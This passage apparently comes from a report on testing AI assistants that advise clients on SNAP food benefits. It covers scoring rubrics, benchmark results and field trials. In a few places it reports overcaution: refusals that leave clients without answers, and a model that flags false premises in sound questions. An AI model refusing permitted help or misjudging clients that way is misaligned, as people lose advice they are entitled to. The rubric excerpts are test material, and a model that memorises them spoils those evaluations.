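| Leaves her with a false belief about whether her savings rule her out | −5 |
| Suggests that she give the money to a relative | −3 |

An assistant that correctly states the federal limit scores −5 with the Ohio client. With the Texas client it scores 0, because she reaches the right conclusion by luck. An assistant that says most states have dropped the limit and suggests the client check with her own state would satisfy Guarino but earn only one point under these criteria, because the client has to do the rest herself. An assistant that follows the instruction can earn all nine points.

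A third brief is needed to check that the assistant hasn't just learned to answer every question with another question. In this one, a student writing an essay asks the same question, has no savings and wants the figure. The instruction works for her too, because it tells the assistant to give the figure before asking anything. An assistant that only replied with a question would annoy her, and the examiner should take off points for it.

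The expected answers also go out of date. Propel's post gives the asset limits as $2,750 and $4,250 and counts 13 states that apply one, but the higher limit was $4,500 in the year to September 2026, according to an earlier USDA memo, and has since risen again. *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility for SNAP* (Paluzzi, 2026) explains that USDA proposed on 10 November 2026 to restrict this form of eligibility, with comments due by 10 December. The proposal, which is not in effect, could cut off more than 6 million people, according to CBS News' *New SNAP proposal would increase food insecurity for millions of Americans* (2026). If USDA adopts it, Ohio may have to apply an asset limit again, and an outdated rubric would then mark correct answers wrong. The test should look up the expected answer in a dated table of state rules, which someone would have to be paid to maintain.

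A harder problem is that the instruction covers only one question. A more general version might be "Before you give someone a threshold, find out whether it applies to her," which would also help with income limits and appeal deadlines. An even more general one would be "Find out what the person needs the answer for," but that is nearly as vague as the federal interview rule, and following it takes the judgement that the instruction was supposed to supply. Language models can do more with a vague instruction than a 1980s program could, and examples help them as they help trainees. But an agency can't tell from the wording alone whether a general instruction will work, so it has to test the instruction on questions that its writer didn't have in mind.

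### What Anthropic and OpenAI already tell their models

Anyone writing such instructions can start from guidance published by the companies that make the models on how literally to take a request. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to "underlying goals and unstated standards". It also asks Claude to volunteer relevant information by default and to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make.

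OpenAI's equivalent for ChatGPT is the Model Spec, which it revises often. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI told models to consider the "underlying intent and context" of an instruction as well as its literal wording. It also told them to address what people imply "without overstepping", and to weigh the downsides of a wrong guess against those of stopping to ask.

Both companies therefore want roughly what a benefits agency wants, and both warn against the mistake a worker makes when she assumes she knows what a client "really needs". Their documents give a model general direction but don't settle particular cases. Only someone who knows about the medical deduction and has noticed the cleaner's age would see that her medicines are relevant to her question about jobs and SNAP. A model may be able to explain the deduction and still not connect it with her, just as a person can know every rule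 in the manual and be a poor interviewer. The agency has to supply the programme knowledge and the examples.

Because the companies have to serve everyone, they also set the balance between answering right away and asking questions first to suit an average user. Most people who ask a chatbot for a figure just want that figure. People asking about SNAP are more likely than most to have something in their lives that depends on the answer, so an agency has good reason to tell its assistant to ask questions first more often.

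### Marking an interview with an actor

Medical schools have marked conversations of this kind since the 1970s. In an objective structured clinical examination, students move through a series of rooms. In many of them, an actor plays a patient from a brief, and an examiner marks the student on a standard form. Marion Bogo and colleagues at the University of Toronto changed the format to suit social work in *Adapting Objective Structured Clinical Examinations to Assess Social Work Students' Performance and Reflections* (2011). After interviewing the actor, each student answers questions about what she did and why, and examiners mark the answers as well as the interview. This can reveal a student who asked the right question for no particular reason. It would be a weaker check on an AI assistant, because a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. The stocking experiment showed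 that people have this failing too.

The largest collection of reliability figures comes from medicine. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett pooled 39 studies in *A systematic review of the reliability of objective structured clinical examination scores* (2011). They measured reliability with alpha, which is near 1 when the parts of a test rank people consistently and near 0 when they don't. The average alpha was 0.78 between items on one station's form and 0.66 between stations, so a student who does well with one patient may well do badly with the next. Communication scores were more consistent than clinical skill scores within a station but less consistent between stations.

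For benefits work, this means a test with one simulated client gives a misleadingly clear result. An assistant might score all nine points with the cleaner and miss everything that matters to a widower with unopened letters. Examiners commonly want an alpha of about 0.8 before they use a test to make decisions about somebody's future. Raising alpha from 0.66 to that level takes about twice as many stations, by the standard formula for lengthening a test. Adding stations is expensive with actors and students. A model can interview hundreds of simulated clients overnight, but the extra clients help only if their problems really differ.

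*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reports a more awkward result. Fourteen medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each conducted two 15-minute interviews with actors. Examiners filled in a checklist of things to ask or do, and also rated each interview overall. The experienced doctors got the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores. One likely reason is that they skipped questions they thought unnecessary, while the students asked everything.

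The experienced doctors' diagnoses were no more accurate than the students', so this doesn't prove that checklists punish expertise. The doctors may have skipped questions they should have asked. Moorhead and Robinson found so many missed problems by reading out a list that a benefits agency shouldn't be quick to excuse an expert who doesn't use one. It is safer to give most of the points for what the client ends up knowing and being able to do, as the savings rubric does, and fewer for asking particular questions. Otherwise, an assistant trained on the rubric would learn to ask for the client's state and savings every time, much as Jobcentre advisers could ask a question just to satisfy their managers' checklist.

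If a model marks the conversations, two experienced workers should independently mark a sample of them to check its marking. Where the workers agree with each other but not with the model, the agency should fix the model or the wording of the rubric. Where the workers disagree with each other, they may want different things from the assistant.

### Whose good answer?

In another of Propel's test questions, a client has a letter saying that she owes about $3,000 in overpayments and asks what to do. Propel uses the question to test whether a model answers in plain enough language, but two answers at the same reading level could give her different advice. A state agency might explain how to set up monthly payments. A legal aid lawyer would probably tell her not to agree to anything yet. The lawyer would want to know how the office calculated the amount, and might ask for a hearing to dispute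 the debt. If she does owe it, the lawyer might ask the state to reduce it, which federal rules allow when a household couldn't pay it off within three years.

Propel expects such differences. It describes the agency as thinking about the effects on all its clients, while the lawyer fights for one. Propel therefore treats its general benchmark and its product test as two tests with a common foundation. It may tolerate a refusal to answer in the general benchmark where a mistake would be serious, but it can mark refusals down heavily in the product test, because a client who gets no answer may spend an hour on hold with the agency.

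Splitting the rubric is right, provided the common part is large enough. The agency and the lawyer can both accept that the answer should give correct figures, mention the deadline and tell the client she can ask for a hearing. An agency may reasonably leave tactics to the lawyer, but it shouldn't instruct its assistant to keep quiet about the hearing. Anthropic's constitution offers clients some protection. A business can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell people what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

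The savings rubric contains the same conflict. The Texas client is $1,000 over the limit, and she may lawfully pay an overdue bill or a dentist and then apply. A legal aid lawyer would tell her so. A state agency might worry about appearing to coach people to qualify, and could leave it out. The rubric gives no points either way, so whoever uses it will have to decide whether the assistant should tell her.

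Agencies also disagree about how far an interview should go. The New Mexico Administrative Code limits it to circumstances that directly affect eligibility and the benefit amount. But USDA (2025), in the latest edition of its interview toolkit, describes the interview as a chance to discuss households' needs beyond SNAP and offer help such as childcare or cash assistance. New Mexico's limit protects people who have to answer an official's questions to get food, but it could also stop a worker from finding out that a client is about to lose her home.

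Instructing the assistant to offer information before asking for any can reduce this conflict. If it says "If you pay for medicines, that could raise your benefit", the cleaner can decide whether to mention her prescriptions. Her answer to "What medicines do you take?" may reveal an illness she has told nobody about. Joyce told the Chicago navigator about her hearing problem after a prompt like the first one. This approach will miss clients who don't realise the information applies to them. For costs that go directly into the benefit formula, the assistant is justified in asking outright, but it only needs to ask for the total.

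Guesses about people are harder to control. An assistant might infer from a client's spelling, her neighbourhood and a partner who "stays sometimes" that she is at risk at home. Telling her so could insult her if the guess is wrong, or endanger her if it is right and her partner reads the message. A rubric can award points for offering every client the same discreet information about help, and deduct points for telling a client the guess.

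Some of what skilled workers do can't go into an official document. The Minnesota navigator's trick with the employer's insurance is one example, and a test that gave points for it would be evidence against its author. The agency can instead write, "If the website rejects someone who seems to qualify, save the message, report the fault and help her apply another way." This is slower, and it may leave a client uninsured that day when the navigator would have got her covered. Moira's sense of which patients deserved an exception is just as hard to publish, because it may include preferences that nobody wants to defend.

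### Can an assistant think before it decides?

*Street-Level Algorithms* (2019), by the Stanford computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, gives a reason to expect trouble even with well-written rules. It applies Lipsky's theory to software that makes decisions about people. No policy covers every case, so somebody has to work out what it means for the cases nobody foresaw. When a human worker sees that a case is odd, she thinks about what the rule is for and adjusts her idea of where the line falls before she decides. An algorithm classifies the case by the line it already has. At best, somebody notices the mistake and retrains it, but by then the decision has already harmed the person. In one of the paper's examples, YouTube's software removed advertising from videos by LGBT creators, who could only complain afterwards.

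Alkhatib and Bernstein were writing about systems that give a verdict in one step. An assistant built on a current language model can do several of the things they thought only people could. Suppose the Texas client says that the $6,000 isn't really hers, because her late sister's children all paid into it for a headstone. The instruction doesn't cover this. The assistant can ask whose name is on the account and whether she could spend the money on herself, look up how Texas treats money held for other people, and tell her which document would help. It can also say that it isn't sure. All of this happens before anyone makes a decision, so the argument as they made it no longer applies to the conversation.

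It still applies to other parts of the system. If the assistant has to pass the case to an eligibility program with one box for savings, it enters $6,000 with no record of the headstone. A test that accepts only yes, no or refuse also leaves out such details, and a developer who trains an assistant on many such tests may be teaching it to stop thinking too early. The assistant also has to notice that the case is unusual. People miss this too, as Tiffany did with the graduate student, but a worker's mistake affects one client at a time. An assistant used by thousands of people may repeat the mistake with every similar client before anyone checks.

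Alkhatib and Bernstein described algorithms that couldn't reflect on a new case but could learn from it later. An assistant is almost the reverse. It may reason well about the headstone but keep nothing from it, and then it has to work the problem out again for the next client. A worker remembers, and tells a colleague or writes a manual, as Amina did. An agency could copy her by having the assistant flag, with the client's consent, conversations that its instructions didn't cover. Each week, an experienced worker could decide which of them should become new instructions and which should become new simulated clients.

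## How well do AI assistants do in tests with simulated clients?

The most detailed public test of benefits advice that uses simulated clients is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which covers SNAP. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, developed it with Code for America and the Center for Civic Futures, which funds trials of new technology in public services. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard of 50 models with a score of 76.9 per cent. That score is not the percentage of questions Opus 5 answered correctly, and it is weak evidence about whether the model can interview a client.

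### How the test works

The benchmark has 459 scenarios from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Each has an opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP in Indiana, and some background, such as the size of the bonus and how often the employer pays one. Each also has a rubric that SNAP policy experts have validated. The rubrics contain 2,931 criteria, an average of between six and seven per question. The published scores come from 230 scenarios that Vals AI picked at random.

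In each conversation, the model under test advises a client played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which works from a written brief. Claude Opus 4.7 then reads the conversation and marks each criterion as met or not met. A model's score is the percentage of all criteria that it meets.

Vals AI first published results in June 2026 and has since revised the benchmark. It tested the original models with and without web search, and in either a conversation or a single reply. In the current version, 1.1, their average score was 28.2 per cent with neither search nor conversation, 32.7 per cent with search alone, 52.7 per cent with conversation alone and 58.4 per cent with both. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of that group, scoring 68.1 per cent with both. Vals AI has tested later models only with both.

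Opus 5 still ranks first on benefits in Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector*, a page with news from as late as 12 November. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, lead an index of finance, coding, legal and tax tasks on the same page. Neither was on the October benefits leaderboard, so the best available model may now score above 77 per cent.

The top scores took a long time. Opus 5 spent an average of 30 minutes per question on its own replies and searches, at a cost of $3.95. Few clients would wait that long in a chat window. Kimi K3 scored 68.2 per cent in about seven minutes for 91 cents.

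### Where the models went wrong

The SNAP experts who worked with Vals AI noticed three weak points, including local procedure, such as how a particular office reschedules a missed interview or replaces a lost benefit card. Offices often don't publish this, so a model can't find it by searching.

The topic scores don't clearly confirm this. Models averaged about 60 per cent on both benefit card and interview questions, slightly above their overall average. They also did nearly as well in states where counties or regions run SNAP (a median of 57.9 per cent) as in states that run it centrally (59.9 per cent), although local offices have more freedom in the first group. The experts presumably based their point on reading the answers. They could still be right, because a topic such as interviews mixes questions about national rules with questions about one office's practices.

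Models also had trouble with recent changes in the law. They did poorly on the new limits on immigrants' eligibility, but scored above average on exemptions from the work rule, which changed at the same time. Vals AI suspects this is because people have written more online about the work rule. If so, models would be less reliable for people affected by changes that get little discussion, but the benchmark's published set has only six questions on citizenship and immigration.

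The third weak point was questions that combine several rules, such as those on household membership, deductions and the state's income limit. Here the topic scores do fit what the experts noticed, with models averaging 54.8 per cent on 43 questions about income and 55.1 per cent on 22 about household composition. The lowest scores, about 41 per cent, were for denials and fraud, but one of those topics had only three questions and the other six.

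Arithmetic is probably not the problem. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how accurately models calculate 18 tax and benefit amounts for 100 American households. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol led the 46 models with 95.0 per cent of its answers exactly right. It scored only 56.6 per cent on Public Benefits Bench, below many older and cheaper models. The two tests differ in too many ways for any one difference to explain the whole gap, but an assistant can evidently be excellent at calculating a benefit and much less good at giving the advice that SNAP experts want.

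Web search helped less than one might expect. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with search than without it. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6 per cent, while Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and scored 68.1 per cent. A model can keep searching without getting closer to an answer that isn't public.

### What a score of 77 per cent means

The score is the share of criteria met, so it doesn't measure how many clients got a complete answer. If a model had a 77 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all seven criteria for a typical question only about one time in six. If its failures were concentrated in the same few answers, about three-quarters of its answers could be complete. When Vals AI introduced the first version, it wrote that the top model gave correct answers 71.7 per cent of the time and that clients therefore got incorrect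 ones nearly 30 per cent of the time, but neither figure follows from the share of criteria met.

The score also weights every criterion equally. Suppose the cleaner whose application was denied asks how to appeal. An assistant could explain what a hearing is, how to ask for one, who may come with her and when the 90 days run out, but leave out only that the office will reopen her application if she hands in her pay slips by tomorrow. The answer might meet six out of seven criteria, but she would still lose a month's benefit.

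The opposite happened in the one conversation that Vals AI publishes in full. A client in Missouri asked how long her remaining benefits would stay on her card now that she no longer qualified. Federal rules let states remove unused benefits either after the household hasn't used the card for nine months, or nine months after issuing them, even if the household still uses the card. The assistant searched for Missouri's choice, couldn't find it, and told the client so. It advised her to plan for the stricter rule by spending each deposit within nine months.

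According to the expected answer, Missouri uses the stricter rule, so the advice would have protected her money. The assistant met three of the five criteria. Vals AI doesn't show which two it missed, but it very likely lost at least one for not stating Missouri's rule. The expected answer also includes a warning that a large balance may attract thieves, which is sensible but much less important than the deadline.

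The scoring method does not discourage long answers, and an assistant that covers everything will usually meet more criteria than one that gives the client only the deadline. The assistant's first reply to the Missouri client included a table, a section on a separate summer benefit and a list of sources, and its second reply was even longer. A client reading on a cheap phone might give up before reaching the useful part.

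A fairer measure would also report how many conversations contained a serious mistake. Vals AI did this in another study, described on its public sector page. It ran 648 simulated conversations between AI models and teenagers, using 72 scenarios written by clinicians, and found that 27.5 per cent of the conversations failed at least one critical safety check. For SNAP, critical mistakes could include missing a deadline or telling an eligible client that she doesn't qualify. Vals AI says it wants to classify its benefits questions by how much is at stake, which would be a good start toward such a measure.

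Marking is another source of error. To choose a judge, Vals AI had SNAP experts mark 20 answers and compared their decisions on 124 criteria with those of four models. Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 100 criteria (80.6 per cent), but a judge that passed every criterion would have agreed on about two-thirds. When Opus 4.7 disagreed, it was usually too strict. It failed 15 criteria that the experts passed and passed seven that they failed, so the published scores may be a few points too low.

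Vals AI doesn't report how often two experts agreed with each other, so 80 per cent might be close to the best any judge could do. The 20 answers also seem to have come from GPT-5.5, so the check can't show whether a Claude judge favours Claude models, which hold four of the top five places. There is no evidence that it does, and the other three candidate judges agreed with the experts almost as often. But a two-point gap between first and second place shouldn't influence anyone's choice of assistant.

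### Did asking questions cause the gain?

Vals AI concludes that models answer more accurately when they ask more and better questions, and it compares the gain from conversation with what happens in benefits offices, where a good interview prevents errors. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the 24.5-point gain suggests.

In the first version of the benchmark, conversation added only about 7 points. The table compares the two versions using average scores for the 12 models that appear in both. Vals AI's published averages for version 1 are a point or two higher because they include Claude Fable 5.

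| What the assistant could do | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Give one reply, without search | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Give one reply, with search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Have a conversation, without search | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Have a conversation, with search | 55.0% | 58.4% |

Without search, the gain from conversation grew by about 17 points between the versions. About 13 of those points came from lower scores for single replies and only 4 from higher scores for conversations, so the models did not become much better at interviewing.

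Vals AI has not explained what it changed. It says it retired version 1 because the scores had "saturated", which normally means that the best models had no room left to improve, but the top score was 71.7 per cent. The numbers of scenarios and criteria stayed the same, as did the models that play the client and mark the answers. The assistants ran different numbers of searches in the two versions, so Vals AI must have rerun the tests, not just re-marked the old answers. One guess is that version 1 gave the assistants some of the client's background with the opening question, and that Vals AI later removed it. That would lower the scores for single replies but barely affect those for conversations. Until the reason is known, neither 7 nor 24.5 is a dependable estimate of how much conversation improves scores.

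Fable 5, the best model in version 1, gained the least, going from 63.4 per cent with a single reply and no search to 65.2 per cent with conversation. Vals AI hasn't published the same comparison for Fable 5 in version 1.1, or for any newer model, so outsiders can't tell whether the current leaders benefit much from talking to the client.

The Missouri conversation gives another reason for doubt, because the assistant never asks the client anything. The client follows up by asking whether the assistant is sure which option Missouri uses, what counts as using the card, and how the notice will reach her before the state removes her benefits.

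The simulated client asks such good questions because her brief lists what a good answer should include: the state's choice of rule, the exact period, the notice, the warning about theft and Missouri's own rule. The brief contains no facts about her life. The model playing her had the answer to her question about which option Missouri uses before the conversation started, and that question points the assistant towards something the rubric probably rewards.

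Part of the gain from conversation therefore probably comes from the simulated client's prompting rather than the assistant's questions. A real client in Missouri is unlikely to know that states have two options, so she wouldn't ask which one applies to her. This is an inference from one published conversation, and other briefs may be better. The Indiana brief gives background facts about a bonus, which a real client would know. Vals AI reports that GPT-5.5 followed its brief 99.89 per cent of the time, but that isn't reassuring if the brief gives away the answer.

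A longer conversation also gives the assistant more chances to mention something on the list. The judge sees the whole conversation, which in the Missouri example includes a final message where the client sums up what she has learned. Vals AI could easily separate these effects by giving the client only facts about herself, forbidding her to raise new topics, and counting how many of those facts the assistant obtains by asking.

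A test with simulated clients could include a comparison in which the assistant gets all the client's facts at the start. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 models tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem, either as one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns, with another model playing the user. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models did 39 per cent worse on average when the same information arrived in pieces. They often guessed an answer too early and then stuck to it.

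This is consistent with the SNAP results. Learning a fact during a conversation is better than never learning it, but a model may still use the fact less well than if it had known it from the start. Advisers make the same mistake when they settle on a diagnosis before the client has finished her story. The models in that study are well over a year old, so newer models may show a smaller drop.

Nobody has tested human navigators on Public Benefits Bench. The caseworkers who scored 49 per cent on hard SNAP questions answered a different set, which was marked differently, so their score isn't comparable. The lack of a human score matters because Vals AI advises states to steer residents away from general-purpose models and towards trusted sources. It also notes that callers to state offices routinely wait more than an hour. Whether a client should trust a chatbot depends on what other help she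 could get that day, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Clients who are harder to help

Two other benchmarks imitate the way real clients ramble, lose patience and contradict themselves. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 conversations with simulated people looking for social services in Indiana. The assistant had to find out what the person needed, search a list of 3,971 real services and recommend suitable ones. Some of the simulated people were impatient, some rambled, and some asked for things the system could not provide.

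The models were unreliable overall, and their results fell sharply when the person contradicted herself or when the assistant had to fall back on another option, presumably because no service met all of her conditions. Navigators routinely face both situations. When the cleaner says that she lives alone and later mentions that her nephew cooks on Sundays, an experienced worker asks about the household. An assistant that silently accepts one of the two statements overlooks the discrepancy, which is the most useful information she gave.

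*Food4All* (2025) tests how well AI assistants help people find food assistance, from SNAP to food pantries, and examines where conversations go wrong. An assistant may ask all the right questions but then search too narrowly and find nothing, or it may find a suitable pantry but leave it out of its final recommendation. These failures need different remedies, and a single overall score would hide the difference. If an assistant asks good questions but searches too narrowly, the agency using it should fix the search rather than rewrite its interviewing instructions.

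### Asking for the missing fact

Other researchers have tested a navigator's skills one at a time, mostly outside benefits. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that were each missing one fact and asked them to pick, from a list, the question that would make the problem solvable. The best models did very well on school maths problems but were right only 40 to 50 per cent of the time on logic and planning problems. Models that could solve the complete version of a problem could not always tell which fact was missing.

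Eligibility rules resemble the logic problems more than the maths ones. To decide whether the nephew's wages count, an assistant has to recognise that the answer depends on whether he and his aunt usually buy food and cook together. The researchers used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far better at logic. Their results are still a reason to test whether a model chooses the right question separately from whether it can apply a rule, since a model that can do the second may not identify the missing fact the rule depends on.

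The largest tests of this skill are in health. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI asked 262 doctors to write criteria for marking replies in 5,000 conversations about health. One of its seven themes is whether a model asks for important information that is missing. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 60 per cent overall, and models generally did worse on this theme than on recognising emergencies. HealthBench marks only the next reply in a prewritten conversation, so it can't show what a model would do with the answer to a question it asks.

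In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google had actors play patients in 159 cases. The actors consulted either a model called AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including aspects of empathy and openness.

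The researchers also had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' consultations, and it did about as well as it had with its own. So AMIE was apparently about as good as the doctors at collecting the relevant facts, and its advantage came from interpreting them. This is the best evidence that a model can match professionals at asking questions, and there is no comparable evidence for benefits advice. The doctors were not used to working by text, though, so they probably did worse than they would in a clinic. Patients also expect a doctor to ask about their symptoms, whereas the cleaner, who asked about jobs, doesn't expect a question about her medicines.

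### Working out an unstated goal

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can discover what a person wants. Its simulated users were planning trips. They began with vague requests and revealed their preferences gradually, often indirectly, so the assistant had to ask questions and interpret hints. On average, the models gave an answer that met all of a user's preferences only 20 per cent of the time. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30 per cent of the preferences by asking.

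That is a low score for a task that many people would find easy, and these models, too, date from 2025. In the test, a traveller who hates early flights knows it and can hint at it. Finding out why the cleaner wants to appeal is similar, since she knows whether she cares more about getting money soon or about being believed. Finding her medical deduction is different, because she can't hint at a need she doesn't know she has.

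AI assistants may often leave out something important when they give advice about money. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (November 2026) announced results from a new benchmark for the financial guidance that general-purpose models give. Vals AI also worked on the benchmark.

### Correcting a false premise

A client who asks, "Since I have a job and can't get SNAP, where is the nearest food pantry?" needs to hear that people with jobs can get SNAP. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the medical equivalent in *Cancer-Myth*, with 585 questions that each contained a false assumption about cancer. They wrote the questions to be difficult, and doctors checked them. None of the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, corrected the false assumption more than 43 per cent of the time.

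These models had extensive knowledge of cancer, and doctors found their answers to real patients' questions generally accurate. Their weakness was that they answered questions as patients put them, without correcting mistaken assumptions. The same problem is likely with benefits. A model can contain the information that people with jobs may get SNAP and still give only a list of food pantries to a worker who assumes they don't qualify.

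The researchers then tried to fix this with better instructions. With these, the model corrected 80 per cent of the false assumptions, but it also claimed to find one 41 per cent of the time in a separate set of 150 questions that doctors had confirmed were sound. A benefits agency could easily repeat this mistake. If it tells its assistant to watch for clients who don't need to appeal, the assistant may start talking people out of good appeals. Any test of this skill therefore needs to include many clients whose assumptions are correct.

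*Cancer-Myth* is also easier in one respect than much of what navigators face, because each of its questions contains a false statement that a model can check against the information it has. Navigators also get questions such as "How do I appeal?", which contain no false statement to check.

### What no benefits test yet measures

No published benefits test appears to measure whether an assistant finds a need with no obvious connection to the client's question. Public Benefits Bench gives each client a background, but the background details in the published examples all relate directly to what the client asks. A better test would include clients whose most valuable fact comes out only if the assistant raises the subject, such as the cleaner with the medicines or a widower with a bag of unopened letters. It would also have to include clients with no hidden need.

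The tests also lack misframed requests. The simplest way to test these would be to use pairs of clients who open with the same words. For example, two women ask how to appeal a denial for missing pay slips, but only one has a stamped receipt. An assistant that gives both the same advice would fail one of them, however well it knows the rules. Propel thinks testers can partly automate checks of such abilities, as well as of plain facts, so testing need not cost much once an expert has written the simulated clients.

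Trust is much harder to simulate. Vargas needed real conversations to see Tina cross her arms. GPT-5.5 answers whatever the assistant asks, because it has no landlord, no immigration case and no fear of the benefits office. A tester could tell it to mention the boyfriend who "stays sometimes" only after the assistant has explained who can read the chat, but the test would then measure whether the assistant does what the tester believes would earn trust.

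The benefits tests also end when the conversation ends. A navigator remembers in October that a client's hours were uncertain in August, and calls to ask about them. She notices when the proof she suggested didn't work, and suggests something else. A test of this follow-up would need a simulated client who comes back several times with new letters, some of them confusing, and a score based on whether the client still had her benefit at the end of the year.

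A comparison with human navigators would be easier to arrange than any of these. Experienced navigators could chat with the same simulated clients for an hour or two each, with the same access to the web, and experts could mark all the transcripts without knowing who wrote them. Google's researchers ran this kind of comparison with 20 doctors. If Vals AI did it with 20 navigators, a state agency could tell whether 77 per cent is a bad score or better than its own call centre would get.

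## What happens when real clients and caseworkers use an assistant?

Public Benefits Bench measures what an assistant tells a simulated client, not whether a real client would get her food benefit back. A few organisations have tried assistants with real clients and caseworkers. Most of these trials were small and used models from 2024 or 2025. Current models would probably give better answers, but that may not be enough, because many of the problems arose in the interaction between the assistant and the person using it.

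### Getting lost benefits back

Propel's app shows people on SNAP their balance, so the company can often tell that someone's benefits have stopped before they ask for help. Guarino reports in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* that about 200,000 of the app's 5 million monthly users miss an expected deposit. This is usually because they have not recertified or have not sent in their periodic report, a form that most households owe about six months after they apply or renew. People tend to call the agency or go to the office, and some reapply, which can take up to a month longer than sending in a late form or a missing pay slip.

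Propel tested two ways of steering people to the quicker fix. In California, about 1,300 people used a web form that asked questions to work out why their deposit was missing. It then suggested the most likely fix. An AI model wrote the form's code, but the form followed a fixed decision tree that staff had edited. California suited the test because it accepts the periodic report up to a month late and lets people file it online.

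The other test, in spring 2025, gave about 1,000 people across the country a chat assistant that combined a language model with a detailed help guide. The assistant helped people find out why their money had stopped, usually from the agency's notice, and then directed them to their state's website or phone line. If it detected that it couldn't help, it passed the case to a Propel employee, who contacted the person. One user in Hawaii mentioned a "smrf", and the model recognised it as the state's Six Month Report Form. Another switched to Haitian Creole mid-conversation, and the model continued in Creole, which nobody had planned for.

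More than half of the people offered the chat used it. In both of Propel's tests, people with help got their next deposit sooner than randomly chosen control groups and were more likely to have their benefits restored in the same month. Guarino calls the gains "modest but meaningful" and gives no figures. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that an assistant can do part of a navigator's job for real clients. It doesn't show that the conversation mattered, because the fixed form helped too and Guarino reports no comparison between them. A missed deposit has only a few common causes, so a well-made list of questions may cover most of what an adviser would ask.

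In both tests, the app detected the problem by calculation before any conversation started. A navigator who kept in touch with her clients might have noticed it too, but she could not watch 5 million accounts. This method only works for needs that show up in the data. When the cleaner's benefit is too low because nobody knows about her medicines, the deposit still arrives on time every month, so the app detects no problem.

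Propel's staff could handle every case the assistant passed on because there were only about 1,000 users. Guarino doesn't report how often they stepped in, so it is hard to say how many people the company would need for 200,000 users a month. Even when the assistant correctly tells users to file the form online, a quarter of Propel's users would first need to set up an online account with their state agency.

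### Clients who think they have applied

Wanda is a virtual assistant for New York's WIC programme, which provides food for pregnant women, new mothers and young children. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* reports that nearly half of the people who used Wanda believed they were starting an application. Someone who believes this may answer a few questions, close the window and wait for a letter without having applied. The caller in the 1990s experiment made a similar mistake when she thought she had left a message for Eve.

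A simulated client can't easily mistake the conversation for an application, because her brief tells her that she is talking to an adviser. An assistant could therefore score well on every question about WIC eligibility and still leave real people worse off than a plain link to the form would. A simple fix is for the assistant to say at the start that it doesn't take applications, and at the end that the client hasn't applied yet and where she can do so.

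Code for America and the state also tried adding live chat, so that people could ask Wanda simple questions and ask a staff member harder ones. But local agencies run WIC in New York, and the state's chat staff couldn't access their systems. When people wanted confirmation that something had happened with their case, the staff often had to send them to the local agency. The state decided to improve Wanda and the website instead.

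When an assistant fails, handing the client over to a person helps only if that person can do something about the client's case. Developers often treat the handover itself as the safeguard. Moira could get people housed because she knew the council's case managers and could ring them. A stranger with the same manual as the assistant and no access to the client's records can offer little beyond sympathy, and the client has to wait again.

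### Good answers that don't reach the user

The clearest measurement of how much can get lost between a model and its user comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each person had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

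When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 95 per cent of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time. These people named relevant conditions less often than people without a model, and were no better at deciding what to do.

Some of the loss came from users leaving out information, which helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more. Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to say.

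Many users also left a relevant condition out of their answer even when a model had named it. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were right, and users were hardly better than chance at choosing among them. Similarly, the cleaner could get a full and correct answer about her denial and remember only that she has 90 days to appeal.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario. A real patient would have more reason to try hard and could describe her own headache. But the participants had the relevant facts written in front of them and no reason to hide any, whereas a benefits client has to pick the facts out of her own life and may be afraid of what the office will do with them.

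The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Newer models know more, but these models did not fail for lack of knowledge. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five later models, including GPT-5.2, in response to a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies. They blame that study's design, which forced the model to choose from four options and stopped it from asking clarifying questions. If they are right, an assistant that can ask questions might recover some of the information users leave out.

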